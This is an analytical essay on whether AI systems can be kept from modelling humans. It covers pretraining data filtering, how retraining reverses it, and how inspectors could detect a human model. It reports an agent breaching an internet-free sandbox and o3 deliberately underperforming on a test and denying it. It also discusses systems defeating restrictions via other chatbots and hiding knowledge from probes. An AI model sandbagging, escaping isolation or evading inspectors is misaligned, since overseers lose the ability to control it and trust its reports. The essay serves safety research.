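How quickly a restricted system learned about people would depend largely on how many judgments they supplied and how detailed those judgments were. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a twenty-word sentence stored as plain text. A thousand written comments of a hundred words each would take up several thousand times as much space. Learning would be quickest if the same few people graded many answers, commented on the reasoning and explained their objections. It would be slowest if a program checked the answers, as it can with many mathematical proofs. Even then, the system might pick up the habits of whoever wrote the checker and of the engineers who choose which version of the system to keep.

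### Access to other AI systems

A chatbot trained on human text already has a human model. A restricted system with access to such a chatbot would not need to learn about people itself. It could ask the chatbot how a cautious engineer would react to a message, rewrite the message and ask again. The system's own parameters might never change, so it could formally comply with the restriction while defeating its purpose.

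Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that in September 2026 an agent OpenAI was training in a supposedly internet-free environment reached an outside chatbot. A restricted system that did the same would gain access to a source much more useful for predicting people than any traces of people in its data.

Developers could also open this route by accident. If a chatbot wrote the training problems, they would contain traces of the human text it had learned from. If a model trained on human text graded the answers, it would pass on human habits of judgment even if no person read the answers. *Thoughts on Human Models* allows only people, or systems that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into precise specifications for a restricted system, so developers could not ask a chatbot to write those specifications.

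This route would probably open sooner if the restricted system worked alongside other agents or shared a network with them. Separate hardware, a short list of simple tools, and grading by programs instead of language models would delay it. These measures could still work if the system became good at reasoning about people, but only while it remained unable to break through them.

### The developers' decision

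The developers could end the restriction at any time by training the system on human data. They would not need to repeat pretraining, since fine-tuning on human text might teach the system a good deal about people. Reversing this would be much harder, because they would have to remove an ability that had already formed.

Developers would often have reasons to relax the restriction. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that people usually leave things they care about out of explicit specifications. A restricted system might design a transit network that meets every stated requirement but has no shelter at the stops. Each such failure would be an argument for letting in a little human data. The restriction might end gradually, without one big decision, as developers approve a set of building regulations, then a customer's old reports, then ratings from a few passengers.

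Competition would add to the pressure. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and that expecting a lasting advantage from early adoption affects when companies deploy systems. They were discussing safeguards such as limits on what an AI system can access. Withholding human data would probably put a company at a greater disadvantage than most of these, since its rivals could train on everything people have written. Shah also expected restricted systems to be uncompetitive.

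Competition from a strong rival or pressure from an impatient customer could lead the developers to lift the restriction while the system still lacked knowledge of people. The restriction would last longer if the developers committed to conditions for lifting it and someone outside the company had to agree that those conditions had been met. These commitments would do little if the developers published the system's parameters or someone stole them, because anyone with a copy could add the human data.

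### Learning about people on purpose

So far, the system has mostly learned about people as a side effect of other work. Shah worried that a very capable system with its own goals might set out to learn about people, and do so very quickly.

He did not explain in detail why the learning would be quick, but there are some plausible reasons. A system trained on difficult science would already be good at forming and testing hypotheses. It might also have stored information about people that it had never needed, such as old prompts and rejected designs. Most importantly, it could choose its own experiments. The earlier example of twenty verdicts works only if each verdict halves the list, and verdicts on designs submitted for other purposes would seldom do that. To learn about its reviewer, a system could submit pairs of designs that differed in one respect and compare her verdicts.

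OpenAI's 2026 study provides slight evidence that incentives may affect whether a model shows awareness of being tested. Researchers told the model that it was in a test and that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. As training went on, signs of test awareness became more common in its reasoning. When a score below that level would block deployment instead, the researchers found no such rise. However, the model had learned from human text, and the researchers measured only what it wrote.

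If incentives matter in the same way for a restricted system, months without any sign of a model of humans would be weak evidence about the months to come. The system might have lacked the information it needed, or had the information but no reason to use it. If it only lacked a reason, the restriction could stop holding within days of the system acquiring one, possibly without anyone noticing.

Good reasoning cannot replace missing observations, though. A system that has seen only computer-generated puzzles, and whose answers go to an automatic checker, has very little evidence about people, however strong its incentive to learn about them. It would have to find another source, such as the internet. Shah's worry is therefore strongest for a system that already has some contact with people or could break out of its isolation.

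### When several routes shorten at once

The restriction stops holding as soon as any one of the five routes opens, which makes it more fragile than layered safeguards. If each route independently had an 80 percent chance of staying closed for a year, the chance that all five stayed closed would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Removing every trace of people from the permitted data would close one route for certain, but would raise that chance only to 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why further cleaning of the data would soon bring little benefit if the other routes stayed as they were.

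Greater capability would make several routes more likely to open. A more capable system could infer more from the same traces, learn more from each prompt, and work out its graders' habits from fewer rewards. It might also find a way to reach another AI system. Because it would be more valuable, its developers could face more pressure to add human data and sell the system more widely. If the chance of staying closed fell from 80 to 60 percent for each route, the chance of the restriction lasting the year would drop from 33 to about 8 percent.

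In this example, the chance of getting through the year is lower in the second case because each route is less likely to stay closed, not because the routes are connected. If all five always opened or stayed closed together, the chance would be 80 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, both higher than with independent routes. Developers who wanted the restriction to hold longer would therefore have good reason to stop making the system more capable once it could do the work they needed.

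## How long has withheld knowledge stayed withheld in experiments?

The experiments that come closest to an answer withheld biology or medicine from AI models, not data about people, and the models were far smaller than leading systems. The largest one that researchers then tried to teach the missing subject had 6.9 billion parameters. Most of these researchers were worried about misuse, since anyone can retrain a model once its developer has published its parameters. They wanted to know how much retraining would restore the withheld knowledge, so they measured durability in text or computing power, not in months. They counted text in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, which average about three-quarters of an English word.

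### How wide a gap filtering leaves

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested the removal of text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a small language model to score every document for harmful content and discarded those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered documents. On a four-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered model 30.8 percent. Filtering therefore removed a third of the accuracy above guessing, (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25). The researchers found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. However, the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to lose,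 and they left retraining to future work.

The researchers also found that a classifier's accuracy in testing did not guarantee a good filter. Their most accurate classifier was a larger model that followed written instructions, but when they used it to double-check the small model's choices, the resulting filter slightly increased weapons knowledge. They suspected that the AI-written documents they had used to compare the classifiers differed too much from real ones.

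Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, produced a much wider gap. They withheld medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. In some of their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they discarded whole documents that a classifier labeled medical, while in others they blanked out only the medical tokens. With token filtering, an article about greenhouse farming that mentions food poisoning once would lose a few words, whereas document filtering would either remove the article or keep all of it.

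The main measure was *loss*, a score of how badly a model predicts text. The largest document-filtered model had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The largest token-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation, and it scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

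Token filtering had no noticeable effect on tests of other sciences or of the humanities, but it slightly reduced performance in biology. When Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold to remove more text, performance fell in every area. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels to simulate errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained with and without viral proteins in their data. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and learned to predict missing amino acids in proteins. Filtering barely changed how well they predicted other proteins. On viral proteins, here too, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones with each increase in size.

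In a test on proteins, larger models learned more about the withheld subject than smaller ones did, though they improved less than models trained on unfiltered data. The test asked models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, for the models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models had still seen related proteins from other organisms.

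The restriction depends on how much an AI system knows in absolute terms, because the system needs only enough knowledge to mislead a reviewer. The 7,000-fold figure is also relative. If the slowdown stayed constant, a developer who used 7,000 times as much computation would get a filtered model that predicted medical text as well as the original unfiltered one. In Rathi and Radford's runs, the slowdown grew with model size, so the developer would need more than 7,000 times as much. But leading models already receive many thousands of times more computation than a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

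### What it takes to close the gap

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability most thoroughly. They trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach them the missing biology from the documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. Two passes through these documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the model's parameters once. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

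The standard test of dual-use biology has four choices per question, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. For a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so the model could not compare them.

The 305 million tokens are about 0.055 percent of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues called their retraining budget "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good training material to be the main obstacle, since the test and its document collection had cost their creators more than $200,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that someone who already had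 the data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. It also interprets the same experiment less favorably, treating the lost performance as recovered by 10,000 steps.

Its own protein models regained the withheld knowledge just as cheaply. When the researchers retrained them on the withheld viral proteins, the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart's predictions after 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. Retraining made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gap that retraining closed.

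Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that models regain knowledge withheld by plain filtering much sooner. Like Rathi and Radford, they withheld medical text, removing the 20 percent of their training text that a classifier ranked as most medical. They then counted how many tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, each model needed to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The filtered model with one billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of a novel.

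They then tried adding *suppression*. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to catch up. "Unlearning" means they filtered the data, then used a standard method after pretraining to scramble the model's medical knowledge.

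| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times slower to catch up than filtering alone. It had almost no effect on general text prediction, but it reduced performance on biology questions slightly more than document filtering alone did, though less than token filtering. Still, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, and retraining eventually undid every method.

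*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about why filtered models are slow to recover. The study took the models published by O'Brien and colleagues and changed their parameters without changing their behavior. After this change, which took little compute, the filtered models' advantage over unfiltered ones could disappear or even reverse. The slow recovery may have been partly due to how the parameters happened to be arranged. If so, a model's ignorance of a subject does not guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly.

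### Removing knowledge after training

Developers could also train on everything and then try to remove what the model knows about people. The results for medicine and biology are discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any retraining, it did about as well as filtering on tests. But when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off. The same retraining restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

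Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method. In their largest model, token filtering took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning, even though the unlearned model had initially seemed far worse at medicine. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model regained its medical ability almost at once, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the model.

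A developer who gave a system human data and later regretted it would therefore have no dependable way to remove that knowledge. If the system then failed a test of what it knew about people, that would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### Why the large and small figures agree

The 7,000-fold slowdown is consistent with a gap that a novel's worth of text can close, because the two figures measure different things. The slowdown measures how little a model learns about medicine from data with the medicine taken out. The 0.10 million tokens measure how quickly it learns once it reads medical papers. By then the model can already read English and knows some biology and statistics, so it needs only the missing vocabulary and facts, which retraining supplies undiluted. The clearest evidence that filtered data teaches little about the removed subject is the Wikipedia experiment, in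 which another 10,000 steps of unrelated text brought the filtered models no closer to the missing biology.

The gap between 305 million tokens in one retraining experiment and 0.10 million in another is harder to explain, since both retrained on the missing subject. Different tests probably account for part of it. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which is likely to improve sooner. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this. Their suppressed billion-parameter model still answered medical questions worse than the model with filtering alone, even after retraining far past the point at which it matched the unfiltered model on medical prose. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that closed the gap fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used fixed settings. The models differed in size and the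 filters in strictness, and nobody appears to have run the two tests side by side.

The teams' results also differ on whether withheld knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of their original training data. Document filtering showed the same pattern in *DETER*, where the tokens needed stayed near 0.1 million while pretraining grew about ninefold, so the share fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 percent. In the protein models, the share rose with size. Differences in design may partly explain the disagreement, because the protein researchers trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, while the other two teams gave larger models more text. None of the teams tested these trends at the size of a leading model. Rathi and Radford warned that the benefit of filtering could eventually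 reverse if very capable models learned a withheld subject from the few samples the filter missed or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers withhold everything written after a certain date, which is broader than withholding one subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Such a model could be used to test whether a system can work out what its makers withheld. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They suggest trying the same with later inventions such as the helicopter, but report no results.

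The nearest test Levine and colleagues have run is programming. The model, talkie, was trained on nothing about digital computers. They gave it and similar models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but progress was slow, and they remained far behind models trained on the web.

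This is mildly encouraging for the restriction, since it suggests that models of this size infer little about a subject missing from their data. But talkie is a weak reasoner by current standards. Christiano was worried about systems much better at inferring withheld knowledge from scattered hints, and nobody seems to have tested one with an early cutoff.

Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep information out by filtering. Old books may carry modern introductions or footnotes, and library records sometimes give the wrong date. The researchers built a classifier to catch such text, but knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed in the 1930s still got into an earlier version with 7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to The Decoder's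 *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers nevertheless express doubt that a second world war will happen and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A model can apparently contain leaked facts without using them consistently.

Other AI systems were another source of leakage. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern systems for turning scanned pages into text sometimes inserted modern facts, so they used older software, although its errors made training much less efficient. Later they used a version of Anthropic's model Claude to grade talkie's answers during fine-tuning, which they concede inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. The grades alone were enough to teach the smaller version to answer in the style of online list articles, which it could not have learned from its pretraining data.

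Even a cutoff date does not give a clean boundary. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and measures how poorly the model predicts historical records from each year. The predictions worsen gradually, starting before the cutoff. The official chronicles that make up much of the model's data end in 1820, because court historians did not compile those for the following decades until 1856. Predictions worsen similarly in models without that cutoff, so the measure cannot show exactly where a model's knowledge ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a related problem with asking models about events directly, based on tests with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leakage, but a correct answer about an earlier event may also have come from a modern account that slipped into the data.

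An easier approach would be to train a model on everything and tell it to act as if it knew less. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which discusses how psychologists could use historical models, reports that telling a modern model to answer as if from an earlier period does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about people would probably fail in the same way.

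Historical models are trained on large amounts of human data, so they cannot show what a system trained without any would infer about people. A model trained only on formal mathematics or program-generated data would be a closer test. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring what such a model infers about people.

### What carries over to knowledge of people

Most knowledge of people is less compact than the subjects these researchers withheld. Developers could probably withhold its compact parts, such as the research literature on persuasion, in the same way. To withhold the rest, a filter as strict as the one Rathi and Radford used for medicine would have to blank out most of each page.

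Small remnants would also matter more. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filtering for quality rather than safety, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy data, even from documents whose words were in random order. A large model would therefore still learn something from human text that a developer had shuffled or partly blanked.

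A system trained on no human text, however, would lack much more than a model trained without medical text. The filtered models relearned quickly because they had already learned the language of the missing documents and the subjects around them. A system trained only on equations and simulations would first have to learn human language. The retraining figures may therefore underestimate how long the restriction would hold if developers kept out human language entirely. If they let in scientific papers or engineering reports, much of that extra time would disappear.

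Suppose a restricted system can read English, and the amounts of text reported for medicine in *DETER* also apply to text about people. Its operators write 1,000 words a day to it, and the developers train each new version on the records. Plain filtering would stop working after 75 days, when the records reached 75,000 words. With suppression, the records would have to reach about 1.6 million words, which would take more than four years. There is no evidence that the amounts for medicine and for people are similar, and requests for bridge designs contain less about people than medical papers do about medicine.

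Suppression would also be an odd way to enforce this restriction, since it requires showing the system the data that developers want to withhold. Each training step goes backward but still runs human text through the network. Glarou and Jaggi found that poorly separated bookkeeping between the two kinds of training could make a model look very ignorant, though nearly all of the extra ignorance vanished within a few steps of retraining. With human data, a similar mistake could leave developers with a system that had processed a great deal of human writing and only appeared not to understand people.

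O'Brien and colleagues saw the difficulty of finding good data as the main obstacle to undoing their filter. That obstacle would do little to keep human data from a system trained without it, because text about people is the easiest kind to find. In all the recovery experiments, a person ran the retraining. A system that could only read documents, without changing its own parameters, would learn differently. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the holding period might end without any retraining.

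Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models could still recognize the missing subject. A simple classifier that read the models' internal signals could separate medical tokens from others almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. They think the filtered models were distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones, because these models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A restricted system might likewise detect that some of its inputs belonged to a subject it had never learned, and if it had a reason to learn about people, this would show it which inputs to study.

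The experiments best support withholding a narrow slice of human data. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers on how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest the same for writing about how developers test and monitor their models, including honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave). Such text is compact, like weapons-related biology. A model trained without it might be slower to recognize a test but would still understand the people who designed the test.

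## Would anyone notice in time that the restriction had failed?

Nobody can say in advance when a restricted system will have read or inferred enough to predict people, so developers would have to keep testing its ability to do so while it was in use. If they missed a failure, the resulting false confidence could cancel the restriction's whole benefit, as in the earlier calculation.

### Delay helps only after an alarm

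Security engineers have a simple rule for barriers that hold for a limited time. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, published formulas for such barriers. In a later article, Schwartau gives the main one as

P > D + R,

where P is how long the protection holds off an attacker, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond. His example is a jewelry store. An alarm detects a smashed window within a second, and the police arrive about two minutes later. A window that holds a burglar back for more than 121 seconds therefore protects the jewels, and an ordinary pane does not. When nobody can measure P, Schwartau advises assuming that it is zero. D + R is then the *exposure*, the time the burglar has inside the store.

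Guards at nuclear sites work by the same logic. The *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides their work into detection, delay and response. Detection is complete only when someone has assessed the alarm as genuine. The IAEA assumes that attackers can eventually get through any barrier, and notes that only delay after the first detection helps the responders. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines the "critical detection point" as the last place on the attacker's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to arrive.

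While the system has no model of humans, developers can prepare, but inspectors have nothing to detect. Warning time runs from when such a model first becomes detectable to when the system uses it dangerously. A restriction that holds for three years and then fails within a week gives less warning than one that starts to fail after six months and takes another three months to fail completely.

### Forty-four days

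Suppose developers test a system every 30 days and need 14 days to respond, which includes confirming the result, agreeing on what to do and cutting the system's access. In the worst case, a human model becomes detectable just after a test, so the developers find it 30 days later and finish responding 14 days after that. To be sure of responding in time, they need at least 44 days between the first detectable human model and its dangerous use. If only 30 days pass, they will be in time only if the next test falls within 16 days, and the chance of that is 16/30, or about 53 percent.

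Real tests would also miss some human models. The table shows how long the window must be, in the worst case, to give developers at least a 95 percent chance of responding in time, assuming each test has the same independent chance of success.

| Days between tests | Chance that one test finds the human model | Tests needed | Days needed, including 14 to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 1 | 44 |
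| 30 | 80% | 2 | 74 |
| 30 | 50% | 5 | 164 |
| 7 | 80% | 2 | 28 |
| 7 | 50% | 5 | 49 |

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a test that checks for the wrong signs will miss the same human model every month.

More frequent testing cannot bring the total delay below the 14 days needed to respond, and even an instant alarm can be useless if the response is slow. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) give an example in *When to Invest in Security?* In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control himself. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8 a.m.

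Developers could respond faster by cutting access at the first alarm and investigating afterwards, but each false alarm would then cause a needless shutdown. If a monthly test wrongly reports a human model 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. A daily test with the same error rate would cause about 18 needless shutdowns a year, and staff might start to ignore its alarms.

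Calendar days are also a poor measure when a system learns from what it reads. In the earlier illustration, operators wrote 1,000 words a day and the restriction stopped working after 75 days. Developers who needed 44 days would have to detect a human model by day 31, when the system had read less than half of the text that would defeat the restriction. If the operators wrote 3,000 words a day, the restriction would fail after 25 days and monthly tests would be useless. Scheduling tests by the amount of text and feedback that had reached the system would make more sense.

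Nobody has measured this window for a restricted system, so a cautious developer would follow Schwartau and assume that it is zero, which leaves 44 days in which harm could happen. At the invented hazard of 1 percent a month used earlier, the chance of a catastrophe in 44 days is about 1.5 percent, compared with 16.5 percent over 18 months without detection. Late detection therefore still helps if the danger is spread evenly over time, but it helps little if most of the danger comes from a single treacherous turn.

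Computer security gives some reason for pessimism. Farhang and Grossklags examined publicly reported hacking and malware incidents up to 2016. In the 150 incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the breach, and only a third were discovered within 60 days. In the four incidents with exact times for both theft and discovery, thieves removed the data after two days to two months, and victims noticed after ten days to a year. Farhang and Grossklags call this a very preliminary first approximation. The data are old, and many victims may not have been testing regularly for a particular failure, as the developers of a restricted system could.

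### A clearer line for inspectors

Whether a test is possible depends partly on what it has to distinguish, and Garrabrant's 2021 argument for the restriction rests on this point. He counted two kinds of thinking as close if someone who can observe a system's internals cannot tell which one is happening.

A system writing a report on a bridge might predict that the reviewer will stumble over a technical term and replace it with a simpler one. It might also predict that she will skim the appendix and put a weak load figure there. Both steps use the same kind of prediction about her attention and differ only in purpose, so an inspector who allowed the first and banned the second would have to identify the system's purpose. Calculating the stress in a girder requires no prediction about her. If the rule bans any thinking about people, the inspector only has to tell the girder calculation from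 the other two steps.

Shah agreed that oversight is harder when the intended behavior is close to manipulation, but he was much more hopeful about the available methods. He mentioned checking whether a particular part of the network becomes active during deception and examining what a system would have done in other circumstances. If he is right, inspectors could detect manipulation even in these harder cases, and the restriction would add less.

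The boundary between physics and people is also less sharp than the girder example suggests. Garrabrant compared the inspection to checking for mutual information between a system and people, but said mutual information was not the right measure. A system that models gravity and the strength of bone already contains some information about how people walk. Another participant, Donald Hobson, suggested measuring only the information about people that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought the right concept might not have been invented yet. So inspectors would have a clearer line in principle, but no agreed definition of it.

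The advantage also disappears once developers permit a little human data. If a system is allowed to model passengers to decide where to put bus stops, inspectors again have to work out the purpose of each piece of reasoning about people.

### The measurement problem

A commenter on Christiano's 2021 post about hiding information about people described a difficulty with checking whether the information stays hidden. In the designs under discussion, developers would train a system until a second program, the adversary, could no longer extract hidden facts from the system's internal states. But this test is informative only if the adversary does not already know those facts.

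Developers could easily test whether an adversary can extract a password from a system. They could train a hundred copies, each with a different random password, and use ninety of them to teach the adversary how to read a password from the internal states. If it could then read the passwords of the other ten, it must have gotten them from those copies, because it had no other way to know them.

Facts about people do not vary in this way, and developers cannot repeat the training in worlds where people are different. To teach the adversary to find knowledge of people, they would have to supply the right answers. The adversary might learn those answers and then give them regardless of what the system knew. If developers gave it too little time or computing power to learn the answers, a system that had learned about people might easily hide this from it. The participant was still interested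 in whether something along these lines could work.

Some facts about people do vary, and developers could vary them on purpose. For example, they could pair each of ten copies of a system with a different reviewer and secretly assign each reviewer a random habit, such as marking down any design that lists its costs first. If the adversary could identify a reviewer's habit from her copy's internal states, that copy must have learned something about her. This would measure how fast systems learn about particular reviewers, but not what systems know about people in general.

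### Testing what the system can predict

Developers could run a simpler test by having the system predict what people do, without examining its internals. No one appears to have published such a test for a system trained without human data, so this one is only an illustration. Developers take records of people choosing between two gambles and write each gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities, which requires no human language. The system then predicts which gamble each person chose. People often refuse a bet with favorable odds if they could lose money, so a system that expects them to maximize their average winnings will often wrongly predict that they take such bets.

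The raw score would be hard to interpret, because a system that knows only arithmetic would get many answers right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a remedy for a similar problem in reading networks' internals. He compares each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what all the available information could predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

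Suppose the rule that people choose the option with the higher average payoff predicts 70 percent of choices, and a model trained on human data predicts 85 percent. A restricted system that predicts 73 percent has recovered (73 − 70) / (85 − 70), or 20 percent, of the difference.

Garg also shows why a change in the raw score can mislead. He trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and tested whether their internal states contained a quantity they needed for this. When he changed the kind of data, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered rose slightly, from 78 to 82 percent, so the lower score did not mean that the networks had got worse at representing the quantity. Developers who replaced their test questions from month to month could make a similar mistake, concluding that the AI's model of humans was growing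 when the questions had only become easier, or that it was not growing when they had become harder.

The test would itself be a source of human data, so developers would have to run it on a copy of the system, delete the copy afterwards and keep the results out of later training.

Developers would also need evidence that the test could detect an AI's model of people. They could train isolated copies of the system on increasing amounts of human text, and record when each copy first fails the test and when it first misleads reviewers in a simulation. The gap between those two points would give a rough estimate of how much warning developers would have. But a copy that learned about people from books might differ from a system that inferred what people are like from reviewers' verdicts.

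A result from ordinary chatbots suggests that this could matter a great deal. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal states. Probes trained on prompts that explicitly stated facts about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer those facts.

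A system could also do badly on tests on purpose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately underperformed on a test based on a fictional scenario and denied it when asked. However, o3 had learned from human text. To hide its knowledge of people, a restricted system would probably need some idea that somebody was testing it and why, so early signs that it had formed a model of humans might appear before it could conceal them. That is a reason to test often from the start. The argument is weaker if the system can reason about agents in general, since it might then suspect an examiner without knowing that the examiner is human.

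Cywiński and colleagues also measured how well an auditor can uncover knowledge that a model denies having. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on 500 questions whose answers always suited a user of one gender. The gender was never stated in the data, so the model had to infer it. They also trained the model to deny knowing the gender. A smaller model then acted as the auditor, guessing whether the user was male or female.

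The best methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of a confession and let the model finish the sentence. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Methods that read the model's internal states also helped consistently, but not as much.

These results are encouraging, but the auditor had an easy task. It knew that the secret was about gender and had only two answers to choose from. Inspectors of a restricted system would not know which facts about people it had learned, and if the system had no human language, they could not ask it to finish a confession.

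### Looking inside

Tests of behavior can miss knowledge that a system has but is not using. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that language models recorded whether a user had signed a message with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could recover this about 72 percent of the time, but the names had no effect on what the models wrote, so a test of the answers alone would have missed it.

Probes can also overstate what a model has worked out. Garg reexamined claims from four influential probing studies, including the claim that language models represent their users' demographics. He compared the probes' scores with what the input text alone could predict. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Where the text explains a high score, the score is not evidence that the model has worked anything out. This problem would be worse for a restricted system whose operators write to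 it in English. A probe might detect a reviewer's impatience from the system's internal copy of her words, even if the system had not inferred that she was impatient.

Holmov and colleagues produced stronger evidence by changing how a model represented its user. After each conversation, they had three ordinary chatbots of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then learned to compress each model's internal state into 128 numbers, so that inserting those numbers into a second copy that had not seen the conversation would make it give the same answers.

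In one chatbot, altering the numbers changed 78 percent of the answers to the chosen value, compared with 21 percent when the researchers altered the full internal state and 13 percent for a random change. Altering the user's apparent intentions also affected whether the chatbot refused the same harmful request. This is good evidence that the human model existed and influenced the chatbot's behavior.

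Their method starts from the model's own answers about its user, which a restricted system might be unable to give or might falsify. The researchers also had to choose the traits in advance, and they chose 13, including gender, education and trust in AI. A restricted system's first idea of its reviewer might be something like "the process that rejects long lists", which matches none of those traits.

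The three chatbots, trained independently by different developers, represented their users in similar ways. Inspectors would have some idea of what to look for if every capable system did the same. But all three had learned from human text, and a system that inferred people from verdicts and traces might represent them quite differently. Inspectors might also have to search widely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a model's inferences about its user are difficult to access because they do not sit at a fixed position in the text it is processing.

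Inspectors who do not know what to look for could use the more flexible tool described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal states. An inspector could ask it whether the system was reasoning about the person who would read its answer. But the oracle learned about people from human text, so the measurement problem from Christiano's comments applies. If it replies that the system expects a tired reviewer, the detail about tiredness may come from the oracle and not the system.

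*Activation Oracles* also lists unreliable answers and poor calibration among the tool's limits, and its tests covered only models with narrow, deliberate modifications. Training an oracle specially for the job can backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the internal states of models that were keeping a secret word, some of which developed blind spots for the concept they were meant to reveal.

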